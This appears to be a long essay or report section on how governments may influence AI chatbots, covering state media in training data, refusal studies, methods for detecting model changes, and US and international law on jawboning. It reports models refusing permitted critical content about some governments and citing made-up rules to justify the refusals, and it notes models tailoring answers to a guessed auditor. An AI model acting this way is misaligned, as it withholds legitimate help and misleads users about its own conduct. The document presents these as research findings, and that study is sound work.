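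No public record traces an official's wish through every step at an American developer, from a meeting to new instructions, changed ratings and a changed model. Apple's guidelines document a change in instructions, but not its cause or its effect on the model. OpenAI's account of the goblins connects a reward to a changed model, but no official wanted that change. Given how training works, it is reasonable to infer that these steps could lead from an official's wish to a changed model, but only a company's internal records could show whether it has used them to please a government. In China, the first part of this process is public, in the law and the testing standard.

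### State media, which need no contact with the company

A government can also make a model gentler about its leaders without the company knowing that anyone wanted this. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a *Nature* paper, reports six studies that found traces of state media in models' answers. It began with China, searching CulturaX, a public collection of web text that developers can use for training, for long passages shared with state media. The comparison used about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and about 200,000 articles from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. About 3.1 million of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, or 1.64%, matched. That is 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share was as high as 24%.

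Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer that blocked those sites would miss most of the copied text. Commercial models were probably trained on it as well. When the researchers gave GPT and Claude models the first half of a distinctive phrase from state media, the models completed it between 3% and 10% of the time, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the Chinese web.

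To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers further trained Meta's Llama 2 on one of three kinds of Chinese text: scripted news, other state-controlled news about similar events, or ordinary web pages. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, almost 80% of the model's answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to China's government than the original model's. The other two kinds of text had a similar but weaker effect. The effect was also weaker in other languages, though still noticeable in Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese.

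This suggested a way to look for the same influence in commercial models, whose training data is secret. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 questions about Chinese politics in Chinese and in English. Nine assistants, who saw both answers in the same language and without labels, judged the answer to the question asked in Chinese more favourable to the government 75% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, they chose it about half the time. Another model, acting as judge, found the same pattern in answers to questions that real users had asked.

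The last study covered 37 countries, including Vietnam, Turkey and Denmark, that are each home to at least 70% of a language's speakers. When a country had less press freedom, GPT and Claude models tended to speak more favourably of its government in the country's own language than in English. The tested models are now old, but Messing, one of the researchers, reports that the pattern holds for current ones, with a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and favourable answers across 38 countries. Newer models also complete state-media phrases much more often than the older ones did.

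The comparison between countries can't show by itself that state media caused the difference, since countries without a free press differ from others in many ways. The Llama experiment shows cause and effect, but in a small model trained on the state media last. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, an article by the researchers, warns that recent documents are more likely to influence a model. Nobody outside the companies can retrain a commercial model without the state media and compare it with the original. Together, the studies still make a strong case that state control of the press affects models, because the fact that Chinese writing generally tends to favour China wouldn't explain why scripted news had more effect than other news about similar events.

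The researchers found no evidence that governments had been trying to influence models. Training text can also work against the invented company's expectation. In countries with a free press, models were about as favourable to the government in the local language as in English, and sometimes less so, perhaps because newspapers use bad news to compete for readers.

Comparing a model's answers across languages can help show how the influence arrived, since state media should most affect answers in the language it is published in. Messing reports that DeepSeek's V4 Pro strongly favours China in both Chinese and English. DeepSeek may have trained the model to do so, as the refusals Pan and Xu found in Chinese models might also suggest, or it may have used more Chinese text in training. As *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points out, a developer's home region affects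 its training data, the languages it supports and its moderation rules, and outsiders have trouble separating these effects.

### Whether alignment research helps censors

Alignment researchers developed many of the methods in this chain to stop models from insulting people or explaining how to build bombs. Ball and Hackemann argue that these researchers are also building "a censor's toolkit". Alignment commonly means making AI behave in line with human intentions and values, but the methods work regardless of whose values they are. A developer can teach a model to refuse questions about a massacre the same way it teaches the model to refuse questions about explosives, so making filters and training more reliable also helps censors.

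Ball and Hackemann accept that the same methods also prevent harm. They cite cases in which people killed themselves after conversations with badly aligned chatbots, and they expect safeguards to matter more as models act with less supervision. Researchers also use preference data from a wider range of people to stop models from neglecting minorities. Without these methods, models would reflect whatever was in their training text, which, on the evidence from *Nature*, includes a good deal of state propaganda. Ball and Hackemann therefore want alignment research to continue. They also want independent auditors to see how companies align their models, better tests for suppressed information, and enough competing models that no company or country decides for everyone.

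Informal pressure can be a danger even where a government could simply ban a model and courts can stop officials from abusing their power, as they can in democracies. A ban is public and deprives people of a useful product, while a model whose answers have been softened keeps working. Courts can act only when someone knows enough to sue.

Ball and Hackemann's argument is strongest on precision. At present, a developer that tries to change one political answer may accidentally change others, as xAI did with Grok, and these side effects help outsiders discover the attempt. With better methods, a company could make its model gentler about one president without changing its other answers. The same precision would let the company block instructions for making a nerve agent without refusing to help with chemistry homework, so researchers have good reason to keep improving these methods.

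## What tests of chatbots can reveal about government influence

Outsiders can measure what a chatbot does but seldom learn why. In July 2026 the Oversight Board published a study which found that models are more reluctant to criticise governments that punish criticism. The Board said it could not determine the cause.

### The Oversight Board's model study

The Board tested ten commercial models in March 2026. It chose five places that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). In each place it picked four targets: an office such as the presidency, a named person, an institution, and the government as a whole. Two of its seven prompts asked for critical material, a protest flyer and a satirical limerick.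 The researchers sent every prompt five times, in English, from an internet address in Australia, and collected 13,524 responses. They used developer interfaces and switched off the cloud providers' extra filters, so the results may not match what people see in a chatbot app.

On average, the models refused 14% of the requests for critical material about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. The Board also counted a flyer or limerick as a refusal if it contained no criticism. Refusal rates on the other prompts hardly differed between the two groups, at 41% for requests for a yes-or-no opinion and more than 90% for requests involving violence. The models were therefore less willing to help someone mock or campaign against restrictive governments than permissive ones, but about as willing to give opinions on either.

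The models differed greatly from one another. The Board's text gives both refusal rates for eight of them:

| Model | Permissive places | Restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

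A table in the same study lists different rates for several of these models, including some refusals by Gemini 3 Flash, so the overall gap is more reliable than the figure for any one model. The study also covered only ten places, and Taiwan doesn't fit the pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of the requests about Taiwan, where people are free to criticise the government, but 7.5% of those about the other permissive places.

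Some refusals cited rules that the Board could not find. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined four of five requests for a flyer against President Erdoğan of Turkey, and one refusal read, "This applies to any political figure, regardless of country." It wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro refused a flyer about Xi Jinping on the grounds that it didn't produce material attacking world leaders, but it wrote every flyer about the leaders of the five permissive places. A user who believed these explanations would wrongly think that the models treated all leaders alike.

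Meta funds the Board through a trust that it doesn't control, and it made one of the tested models, Llama 4 Maverick. The Board says that Meta had no role in the research. The results show little sign of favouritism, since Llama 4 Maverick has one of the wider gaps in the table.

### What could explain the gap

The Board thinks several causes may be at work together. Each of the likely ones predicts something that researchers could look for:

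| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The model learned from its training text that people avoid criticising certain rulers | Refusals vary from one attempt to the next, change with the language, and spread to related subjects |
| The model is cautious about users' safety | Refusals fall when the user is clearly out of the government's reach |
| The developer deliberately restricted the subject | Refusals are consistent and begin with a particular version, prompt or filter |
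| A government pressed the developer | A restriction follows an official's action, or is strictest where the government can do the company most harm |

Government pressure and deliberate restriction by the company are compatible explanations, because a company might restrict its model in response to pressure. It could also respond by making the model more cautious in general.

The Board's results give some support to the safety explanation. Most of the models refused flyers more often than limericks, and a flyer is more likely to get someone arrested. When models answered that there were no good reasons to protest against a restrictive government, 57% of their rationales mentioned "risk", compared with 12% for permissive governments. The flyer prompt also began by saying there was a protest in the country concerned, so a model might well assume the user would hand out the flyer there. The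 Board worries about a demonstrator in Brisbane who wants to speak out against Saudi Arabia, but its prompts didn't describe such a person. Researchers could change the protest's location to Brisbane and send the prompts again. If the refusal rate fell to the level for Chile, concern for users' safety would be the best explanation.

Safety is a weaker explanation for Taiwan, where people are not imprisoned for flyers against the president. A more plausible explanation is that a model may have learned to treat the whole subject as delicate, because much of what people write about Taiwan concerns its dispute with China. State media in the training text could have a similar effect, since Waight and colleagues found that it can make a model describe a government more gently.

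The refusals don't closely follow governments' power over the companies. Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused all five requests for a flyer about the king of Cambodia, which is presumably a small market for Google. It wrote all five about Erdoğan, although Turkish prosecutors had opened an investigation into Grok's insults to him the year before. Gemini 3 Flash wrote every flyer. If Google had adopted a policy to satisfy Cambodia, it would probably have applied it to both models. These results are evidence against pressure as a general explanation for the refusals, but they don't rule out pressure in a particular case.

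In a better-controlled experiment, Liu and colleagues changed only the country in otherwise identical requests. Chinese models refused far more of the requests set in China, which general caution can't explain. The experiment doesn't identify who caused the restriction, however, and the researchers don't claim that regulation did.

### Tests of tone, omissions and political lean

A model can also favour a government even when it answers a question. In late 2024 Buyl and colleagues asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures, in as many of the United Nations' six official languages as each model supported. In a new conversation, each model then rated how positive its own description was. This method doesn't require models to state opinions, which they may refuse to do or do inconsistently. Their paper, *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, compares Chinese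 models answering in Chinese with American models answering in English. The Chinese models were more positive mostly about Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders, and the American models mostly about Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists.

Models from the same country also differed. Compared with other Chinese models, Baidu's leaned towards figures who support China and Russia, and Alibaba's towards those who support the United States and Europe. Both companies answer to the same regulator, so regulation can't be the whole explanation. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu was serving the Chinese market while Alibaba wanted to compete abroad, but the researchers did not try to identify the causes of the differences they measured.

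In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), who include some of the same researchers, searched these descriptions for refusals and omissions, covering 14 models and 2,371 of the figures. Two Russian models, GigaChat and YandexGPT, refused most often when asked in Russian, and also when asked about people born in Russia. When asked in Russian about Hunter Biden, for example, YandexGPT gave no information and pointed the user to a web search. The pattern of refusals suggests that the two models' developers had a domestic audience in mind.

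The form of a refusal can help show how a chatbot was restricted. Noels and colleagues distinguished error messages, stock replies repeated word for word in many answers, and refusals worded differently each time. The first two probably come from a separate filter, and the third probably comes from training. But some of the varied refusals came from models that lacked information about the person in the question.

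To find omissions, Noels and colleagues looked for facts that at least 80% of the models mentioned, such as a politician's part in a war crime, and recorded which models left them out. Most of the models were Western, so this standard may count a non-Western model's different emphasis as an omission. Models that wrote shorter answers tended to omit more. The researchers call all of this "censorship", but add that it is often impossible to tell whether anyone intended it.

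In the Washington Post's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, Schaul (2026) asked several models more than two dozen questions about American politics, limited each answer to 30 words, and marked whether it contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43% and Grok 4.3 in 40%. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of its answers.

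OpenAI told Schaul that it could not replicate the findings, and Anthropic said that Claude usually has more room for context. Anthropic's objection is reasonable, because 30 words leave little space for a second argument. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) raises another difficulty with such tests. Researchers put the same questions to six models, varying only the identity of the person asking, and argue that some of the left-wing lean in these tests may reflect the model's guess about who is testing it.

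The Post ran its test 11 months after Trump's "woke AI" order, and the results don't support the fear that companies had tilted their models to the right. But a single test measures a model's political lean at one point in time, so it can't show whether that lean has changed. GPT-5.5 could lean left, but less than it would have without the order.

### Testing the same models repeatedly

Researchers have to test more than once to detect a change. In 2025 Brookings gave seven chatbots two political quizzes, using the same wording as a 2024 study so that it could compare the results. Among the mainstream chatbots, only Grok had clearly moved to the right. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused far more of the questions than its predecessor, even when the researchers insisted. A company might want that change because it is nervous about the administration or because it thinks its model shouldn't take political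 positions.

Frequent tests can date a change in a model more precisely than two tests a year apart can. For *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), Dai, Lurie and colleagues built a system that asks models every two weeks to repeat Wikipedia pages on 421 subjects. The researchers kept the text of the pages the same, so a new refusal must come from the model, its filters or chance. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while its rates on related topics stayed fairly stable. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing 20% of the pages on abortion, having refused none before. That week the Texas legislature passed a bill that allowed people to sue distributors of abortion pills. OpenAI had not announced either change in its models.

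The 20% figure for abortion amounts to only two pages. But when abortion refusals also rose on GPT-4.1, Dai and colleagues sent it some of the pages another 100 times each. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused an unrelated page about skilled workers, so chance is an unlikely explanation. They say they can only speculate about the cause. GPT-5's refusals mentioned medical instructions and dosages, which would fit an ordinary safety rule as well as fear of lawsuits in Texas. Even if the bill was the cause, OpenAI would have been overreacting to a proposed law, without a request from any official.

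Companies also change their services for reasons unrelated to governments. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) asked five chatbot configurations to score presidents' decisions twice a day for 30 days. He found three changes in the services that were barely visible to users, if at all. In one, Claude Opus 5 gave markedly more neutral answers on five days in the week before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. If a senator had attacked Claude that week, the timing would have made the change look like a result of government pressure.

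Longer projects have found similar shifts. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election Season* (2025) put over 12,000 questions to 12 models over more than 100 days. According to Vasilyev, some of the abrupt changes it found matched known updates, while others had no explanation. He also cites a 36-week study by Nogueira and colleagues in which ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude moved slightly to the right and hedged more. The Brookings quizzes could easily have missed a shift that small.

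### Comparing versions before and after an event

To measure the effect of pressure, researchers need to separate it from these ordinary changes. They could take a known event, such as the Missouri attorney general's letters of July 2025, and compare versions of a model from before and after it. This is easier when the version names include dates, as they often do. The researchers would need two sets of prompts. The targeted prompts would cover what the official complained about, such as ranking American presidents on antisemitism. The untargeted prompts would be as similar as possible but cover something he had not mentioned, such as ranking French presidents.

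Suppose the model's refusal rate rises from 10% to 25% on the targeted prompts and from 10% to 14% on the others. The estimated effect is

(25 − 10) − (14 − 10) = 11 percentage points.

The researchers subtract the four-point rise because the newer version seems to have become that much more cautious about everything. They assume that, without the letters, refusals on the targeted prompts would also have risen by four points. They can check this assumption by testing several earlier versions. It would be much more credible if the two rates had always moved together until the letters arrived.

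Using more prompts also makes the estimate more precise. With 400 prompts in each set, the margin of error is about 7 points if the answers are independent, so the effect could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 18 points. With 100 in each set, the range would be about −3 to 25, and the researchers couldn't rule out that there was no effect.

Choosing the untargeted prompts is difficult. If they are too different from the targeted ones, the new version may treat the two sets differently for reasons unrelated to the letters, but if they are too similar, the company's response to the letters may affect both. Training a model to avoid one subject often changes its answers on others. The four-point rise on the untargeted prompts might be a side effect of the letters, in which case the true effect on the targeted prompts would be 15 points.

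The researchers should also keep the questions' wording and language, and the questioner's apparent identity, the same throughout. Any effect of a model's guess about who is asking would then largely cancel out when the two versions are compared. They should test the public chatbot as well as the developer interface, since a company may have changed only the chatbot's system prompt. Companies retire old versions, so someone has to collect the earlier answers before anyone knows which officials will complain, or about what.

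Even if a chatbot's answers clearly changed after an official sent the company a letter, pressure might not be the cause. The company might have been responding to news coverage of the letter or to customers' complaints about the same answers, or it might have decided that the official was right. Comparing companies that received letters with those that didn't would help, because all of them would have seen the same news.

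### When companies change early

This design misses anticipatory compliance. Suppose officials had been attacking chatbots for months, and the company made its model more cautious about presidents before any letter arrived. The earlier version would then refuse, say, 18% of the targeted prompts instead of 10%. With the other figures unchanged, the estimated effect would be (25 − 18) − (14 − 10) = 3 points. If the company had made the whole change early, the estimate would be zero, even though users would get the same refusals as in the first example.

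Comparing companies creates a similar problem, because a company that received no letter may read about its rivals' letters and change its chatbot too. If the effect is 11 points at a company that received a letter and 9 points at one that only read the news, comparing them gives an estimate of only 2 points. This estimate shrinks as fear of the government spreads among companies. A large estimate is therefore some evidence of pressure, but an estimate near zero is weak evidence that there was none.

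Researchers could start earlier, before the election that brought the officials to power. But over a longer period, companies replace whole generations of models and much else changes, so the difference is harder to attribute to any one cause. The Brookings comparison has this weakness.

Researchers could also compare companies by how much each has to lose. If developers with large federal contracts became more cautious about the president than those without, that would suggest pressure, although government suppliers may be more cautious anyway. Researchers could also compare refusal rates before and after a threat ends. If a chatbot's refusal rate fell soon after a court restrained an official, the earlier refusals would be hard to explain as concern for users' safety. If the rate didn't fall, the researchers would learn little, because a company may leave a restriction in place to avoid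 the work of removing it.

### What company records would add

Outsiders can tell only when a model was released, but a company's records could show when it made the decision. If staff rewrote the instructions to raters in April, a letter sent in July can't have been the reason, though an earlier threat might have been. Scores from unreleased versions could show when the refusal rate rose from 10% to 18%, and the record of changes to training could show which change raised it.

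The company, unlike outsiders, could also train two copies of a model that differed only in the disputed instruction and compare their answers. That would measure the instruction's effect directly, without untargeted prompts or assumptions about what would have happened otherwise. To learn why the company had introduced the instruction, investigators would still need the messages and meeting notes from the time and a list of the company's contacts with officials.

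Records from companies that received no letter would matter just as much. If a policy manager at one of them had forwarded a news story about the letters and asked for fewer answers about presidents, that message would explain the 9-point effect in the example. Investigators could still miss decisions that nobody wrote down. An engineer who leaves a question about the president out of a test to avoid possible trouble may never tell anyone why.

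## Where persuasion ends and coercion begins

In the United States, officials may try to persuade a company to drop speech they dislike, but the First Amendment forbids them to coerce the company. Proof that an official's letter changed a model would therefore not be enough to show that the official broke the law. Courts developed the rule against coercion in disputes over books, insurance and social media, and they have not settled how it applies to a chatbot's answers.

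### How the Supreme Court drew the line

In the 1950s Rhode Island created a commission to keep unsuitable books away from young people. The commission sent distributors lists of titles it found objectionable and told them it could recommend prosecutions, though it couldn't ban books or punish sellers itself. A police officer would then visit to ask what they had done about the titles. One distributor withdrew the books, and four publishers sued and won in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). As the Supreme Court summarized the case in *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024), the distributor had "reasonably understood" the commission to be threatening him, so his compliance was "not voluntary".

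Maria Vullo, the defendant in that later case, regulated insurers in New York. The National Rifle Association (NRA), which campaigns for gun rights, offered its members insurance through companies she supervised, and some of the policies broke state law. According to the NRA's complaint, she told executives at Lloyd's of London in 2018 that she would be less interested in unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. The chairman of another company had already called the NRA and said he was dropping it because he feared losing his licence. All nine justices agreed that Vullo had violated the First Amendment if these allegations were true. The illegality of the insurance didn't excuse her, and it made no difference whether Lloyd's saw her offer as a threat or an inducement. But the ruling only allowed the NRA to continue its lawsuit. In 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo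 was immune from damages because earlier cases had not made clear enough that her conduct was unlawful.

Judges ask whether a reasonable person would take the official's message as a threat. Bloomberg Law's *NRA Ruling Doesn’t Clarify Boundaries of Official Censorship* lists four factors that the lower court in Vullo's case considered: the wording and tone, the official's power over the recipient, whether the recipient perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences. SCOTUSblog reported that Justice Neil Gorsuch called such factors merely "guideposts". The official's power is relevant but "certainly not dispositive", according to a passage reprinted by Reason.

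Two letters that Volokh described to the Senate show how fine the distinction can be. In 1980 a New York City official asked department stores not to sell a board game that mocked people on welfare, saying their cooperation would be "a genuine public service". An appeals court found nothing wrong with this. Years later the president of the city's borough of Staten Island wrote to a billboard company about an anti-gay sign. He remarked that the company earned "substantial economic benefits" from its billboards there and asked it to contact his lawyer. The same court held that a jury could find an implied threat, although he had no more direct power over billboards than the other official had over shops.

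Volokh, who was one of the NRA's lawyers in *Vullo*, suggests that courts borrow an idea from labour law. Judges recognise that workers may take an employer's remarks about a union as a threat because they depend on the employer for their wages. A company that depends on its regulators may take their requests the same way. Volokh also doubts that a disclaimer removes the threat. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) promised platforms in its emails that it wouldn't retaliate if they ignored its information. But CISA had no regulatory power over them, and its promise didn't cover the agencies that did.

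### What happened in *Murthy v. Missouri*

The Supreme Court ruled against the plaintiffs in *Murthy* (2024), the case about the Biden administration's pressure on social media, without deciding whether the pressure was coercive. The plaintiffs, two states and five social media users, wanted an injunction against future pressure. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the majority over Alito's dissent, held that they had to show a substantial risk that a platform would soon restrict the speech of at least one of them because of an official they had sued.

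The plaintiffs couldn't show that government pressure was likely to cause future restrictions on their posts. The platforms had their own reasons to remove posts about COVID-19, and had begun restricting the plaintiffs before the government messages at issue. Jill Hines, a health activist, came closest to connecting a past restriction with an official. But she sued in 2022, when the pressure had largely subsided, so she couldn't show that it was likely to lead to another restriction.

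Barrett also rejected several arguments that a chatbot's users might want to make. The plaintiffs said they were censoring themselves, but she held that people can't create a right to sue by acting on fears of something that may never happen. They claimed a right to hear what others had posted, and she replied that a listener needs a specific connection to the speaker to sue. They also complained that platforms were still enforcing rules adopted under pressure. She answered that platforms were free to keep those rules once the pressure had stopped, so an injunction against officials probably wouldn't change anything.

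The case returned to a trial court in Louisiana, where Trump's Justice Department now represented the defendants. The parties settled in March 2026, and a judge approved the settlement, known as a consent decree, ending four years of litigation, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Biden-Era Social Media Censorship Lawsuit Ends* (2026). For ten years, the decree bars the Surgeon General, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and CISA from threatening five social media platforms into suppressing the plaintiffs' protected speech. Officials may still say a post is wrong, as long as they don't add "a threat of punishment", in the wording quoted by the Free Speech Center's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)*.

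Some Republicans present the decree as proof that the Biden administration censored Americans. DiResta (2026), in *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don’t—Establish*, points out that it contains no such finding or admission, and that the government had a political reason to settle because it agreed with the people suing it. Oddly, the decree leaves out the White House, which an appeals court had found to be coercive, but binds the CDC and CISA, which that court had criticised for encouraging platforms too heavily, not for coercing them. The decree doesn't cover chatbots, although Meta and Google, which own three of the five platforms it covers, also make AI models. In May the Justice Department (2026) announced a settlement in *Berenson v. Biden*, another lawsuit over pressure on social media, so that case won't clarify the rule either.

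### Who could sue over a model's answers

Andrew Bailey's letters about how chatbots ranked the presidents look coercive on the four factors. He could enforce consumer law as Missouri's attorney general, he threatened to investigate, and he wanted the companies' products to give a different opinion. Senator Blackburn's demand that Google shut Gemma down is harder to classify. Her tone was just as harsh, but one senator can't penalise a company. In 2023 a federal appeals court found no coercion when Senator Elizabeth Warren urged Amazon to stop promoting a book that she said spread falsehoods about COVID-19, partly because she had no power to penalise Amazon. Blackburn's complaint was also stronger than Bailey's because it concerned a false accusation of crime, which the First Amendment protects much less than opinions about presidents.

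A rule against coercion is of little use unless somebody can bring a case. The developer is in the best position to do so because it received the message and knows what it changed. But a developer that complied to avoid trouble with the government is unlikely to sue it. The Senate Commerce Committee's summary of a bill on jawboning, *The JAWBONE Act* (2026), observes that companies prefer to say they acted independently. Such a statement then becomes evidence against anyone else who sues. Start-ups also rarely have the money or staff time for a lawsuit, as a16z points out. Anthropic did sue, but only after it refused the Pentagon's demand and the government punished it.

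A user has a somewhat better argument than the readers in *Murthy*. Someone who asks a chatbot to compare two presidents and gets a refusal has lost an answer meant for her, which is a closer connection to the speaker than a general interest in other people's posts. She would still have to trace the refusal to an official by showing that the official pressed this developer on this subject before the refusals began, and that the developer wouldn't have made the change for its own reasons. To get an injunction, she would also have to show that stopping the official would bring the answer back, but a developer that has trained the refusal into its model may well leave it there. Most users would never get this far, because a softened answer doesn't look like a refusal.

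The person described in a model's answer usually has no complaint, because officials who want gentler answers about the president are helping him. A critic would be injured if officials got a model to describe her more harshly, but she would struggle to prove the cause because models also invent faults in people without government pressure. If officials got a model to stop citing a newspaper's reporting, the newspaper would resemble the publishers in *Bantam Books*, except that the publishers could find out that a distributor had withdrawn their books, while the newspaper might not notice any change.

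Anticipatory compliance is even further from the courts' reach. Under *Vullo*, a plaintiff must point to conduct by an official that could reasonably be understood as a threat. If a developer makes its model more cautious about presidents because it has read about a rival's troubles, no official has said anything to it, and there is nobody to sue. The rival can challenge its own punishment, but the companies that became more cautious because of it can't, and neither can their users. A vague statute is easier to challenge because a court can strike it down for vagueness. It would be hard to extend the coercion rule to cover this kind of fear. Companies worry about almost everything powerful officials say, so a rule based on their worries would prevent officials from criticising them.

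### Whether a model's answers are speech

Most of these lawsuits also assume that the First Amendment protects what a model writes. FIRE's *Why we shouldn’t let the government hit mute on AI speech* argues that it does, because AI is a tool for expression, and the engineers who build it and the people who prompt it are practising a craft, much as writers and film directors do. FIRE warns that if courts disagree, officials won't need to apply pressure, since they could order the outputs they want. That is a reason to hope that model output is protected, but it doesn't show that it is. A stronger argument is based on the reader's rights. In 1965 the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda by post from abroad, without asking whether its foreign authors had any rights under the American Constitution. By the same reasoning, a user might have a right to read an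 answer that has no human author.

The opposing argument is that a model's output isn't anyone's speech. The legal scholar Peter Salib argues that a model has no constitutional rights, and that its developer doesn't know what it will write and so isn't communicating through it. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued after her 14-year-old son had long conversations with a chatbot and killed himself. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, declined at that early stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count. Treating every output as protected speech would also make it harder to hold a company responsible when its product encourages a child's suicide.

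The argument for protecting a model's values from government pressure is stronger when the developer chose them deliberately. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court majority treated a platform's selection of posts under its own content rules as the platform's expression. A developer that writes a behaviour specification and trains its model to follow it is making similar choices. The argument is weaker for values that the developer merely let stand, and for accidents such as Gemma's false story about Blackburn, which nobody at Google chose. Barrett, who joined the majority in *Moody*, wrote separately that the conclusion might differ if a company left such judgments to an AI tool.

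### The JAWBONE Act

In June 2026 Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced the *JAWBONE Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) to make these lawsuits easier. It would forbid federal agencies and employees from coercing, or trying to coerce, a broadcaster, an online platform or an AI provider into changing lawful expression. Coercion would include implying that something unfavourable might happen. A court could consider the official's tone, power and mention of consequences. It could also consider whether the message was private, carried a disclaimer, offered useful facts or helped the company comply with existing law, and whether it led the company to act against its own policies.

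Anyone harmed could sue for compensation and legal costs. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, people whom federal officials have censored can currently get only an injunction, which is useless once the official has left office. If the government asked a judge to dismiss the case, the judge could give the plaintiff 30 days, and then 30 more, to gather evidence for a reply. State attorneys general could sue on behalf of their residents, which *Murthy* didn't allow. Plaintiffs would not have to prove that the coercion had worked. But Congress can't waive the Constitution's requirement of an injury, so a user would still have to link an official's threat to some harm to herself.

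The bill would also require agencies to send their communications with these companies about expression to a central portal at least every 120 days. A public website would summarise each one and identify any request, "whether implied or express", to change content. Officials could redact what freedom of information law exempts, though the leaders of two congressional committees would see the full record. Companies could file complaints through the same site, and inspectors general would audit the agencies every two years. The system would still depend on employees reporting their own communications, which is a weakness because, as a16z notes, a telephone call leaves no paper trail.

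The bill fits AI less well than it fits social media. It bars officials from coercing a platform into changing its moderation policy. For AI systems, it bars coercion to change the information they generate or to limit who may use them, but it doesn't list changing a policy. A developer that rewrote its behaviour specification under threat could argue that this also changed the model's answers, though a court might want to see which answers changed. The bill also defines "information" as expression that the First Amendment protects, so if courts decide that model output isn't protected speech, the ban would cover very little of what models write.

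The bill would also miss most of the American episodes that have become public. It appears to cover only the federal executive branch, but Bailey was a state official, and Blackburn and Jim Jordan are members of Congress. It exempts instructions about an agency's own use of an AI system, which probably excludes the terms the Pentagon demanded from Anthropic and the conditions in Trump's "woke AI" order. It also exempts lawful investigations that don't violate the First Amendment, so the Federal Trade Commission could argue that it was enforcing the law. The clearest case the bill would cover is a threatening call from a White House aide to a developer, and such calls are the hardest kind of pressure to document without a law like this.

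Roll Call's *Push to restrict ‘jawboning’ advanced by Senate Commerce panel* (2026) reported that the Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill by 18 votes to 10 on 16 September. Maria Cantwell, the committee's leading Democrat, objected to the parts on AI. She argued that the exemption for enforcing the law would protect few official conversations about models, because no federal standards for AI exist. Her example was an Energy Department employee who is sued for asking a company to stop its model from explaining how to enrich uranium. The example isn't entirely convincing, because the bill prohibits coercion and merely asking isn't coercion. But the company might reasonably hear a threat in a request from such a powerful department, so a cautious employee might not make it. Cantwell's amendment to remove AI communications and the portal from the bill failed by 15 votes to 13. Cruz disagreed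 with her reading but promised to work with her on the AI provisions.

The committee also narrowed the exemption for investigations to those under federal law. In *Senate Committee Passes Bi-Partisan Bill to Protect Against Government Jawboning* (2026), the Knight First Amendment Institute urged the full Senate to pass the bill quickly. EFF also welcomed the bill, noting that victims of jawboning often can't tell what has happened to them. The bill still had to pass both the Senate and the House, and it was unclear when the Senate would take it up (Shepardson, *US Senate panel approves bill to bar government officials from pressuring networks*, 2026).

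### The human rights test

International human rights law starts instead with whether a restriction on expression has a legal basis. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that more than 170 countries have joined, requires any such restriction to be "provided by law", to serve one of a few listed aims, such as national security, public health or other people's reputations, and to be necessary for that aim. The UN committee that monitors the treaty says that the law must be public, must be precise enough for people to know what they may do, and must not give officials unlimited discretion.

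Informal pressure fails the first step because, by definition, no binding rule contains the demand. If an official privately threatens a developer until its model stops giving instructions for suicide, the aim is public health and the restriction may well be necessary, but it still fails because users can't look up the rule or challenge it. Under the treaty, the government should pass a law instead. Officials may cite a statute as their authority, as Bailey did, but a general ban on deceiving consumers doesn't specify how a model should rank presidents. Laws that are too vague to follow also fail. China's requirement to uphold "core socialist values" may well fail for this reason, although China has signed the treaty without ratifying it.

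A government could reply that it hasn't restricted anything if the company was free to refuse. That reply is fair if the government only used persuasion, so human rights lawyers also have to separate persuasion from coercion. Their test has one advantage for a chatbot's users, because the treaty protects the freedom to "seek, receive and impart" information. It therefore covers a person who never receives an answer, whereas the plaintiffs in *Murthy* failed when they sued as listeners. But American courts won't enforce the treaty directly, because the United States ratified it on the condition that it would not create rights people could sue on.

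### Whether officials should press companies at all

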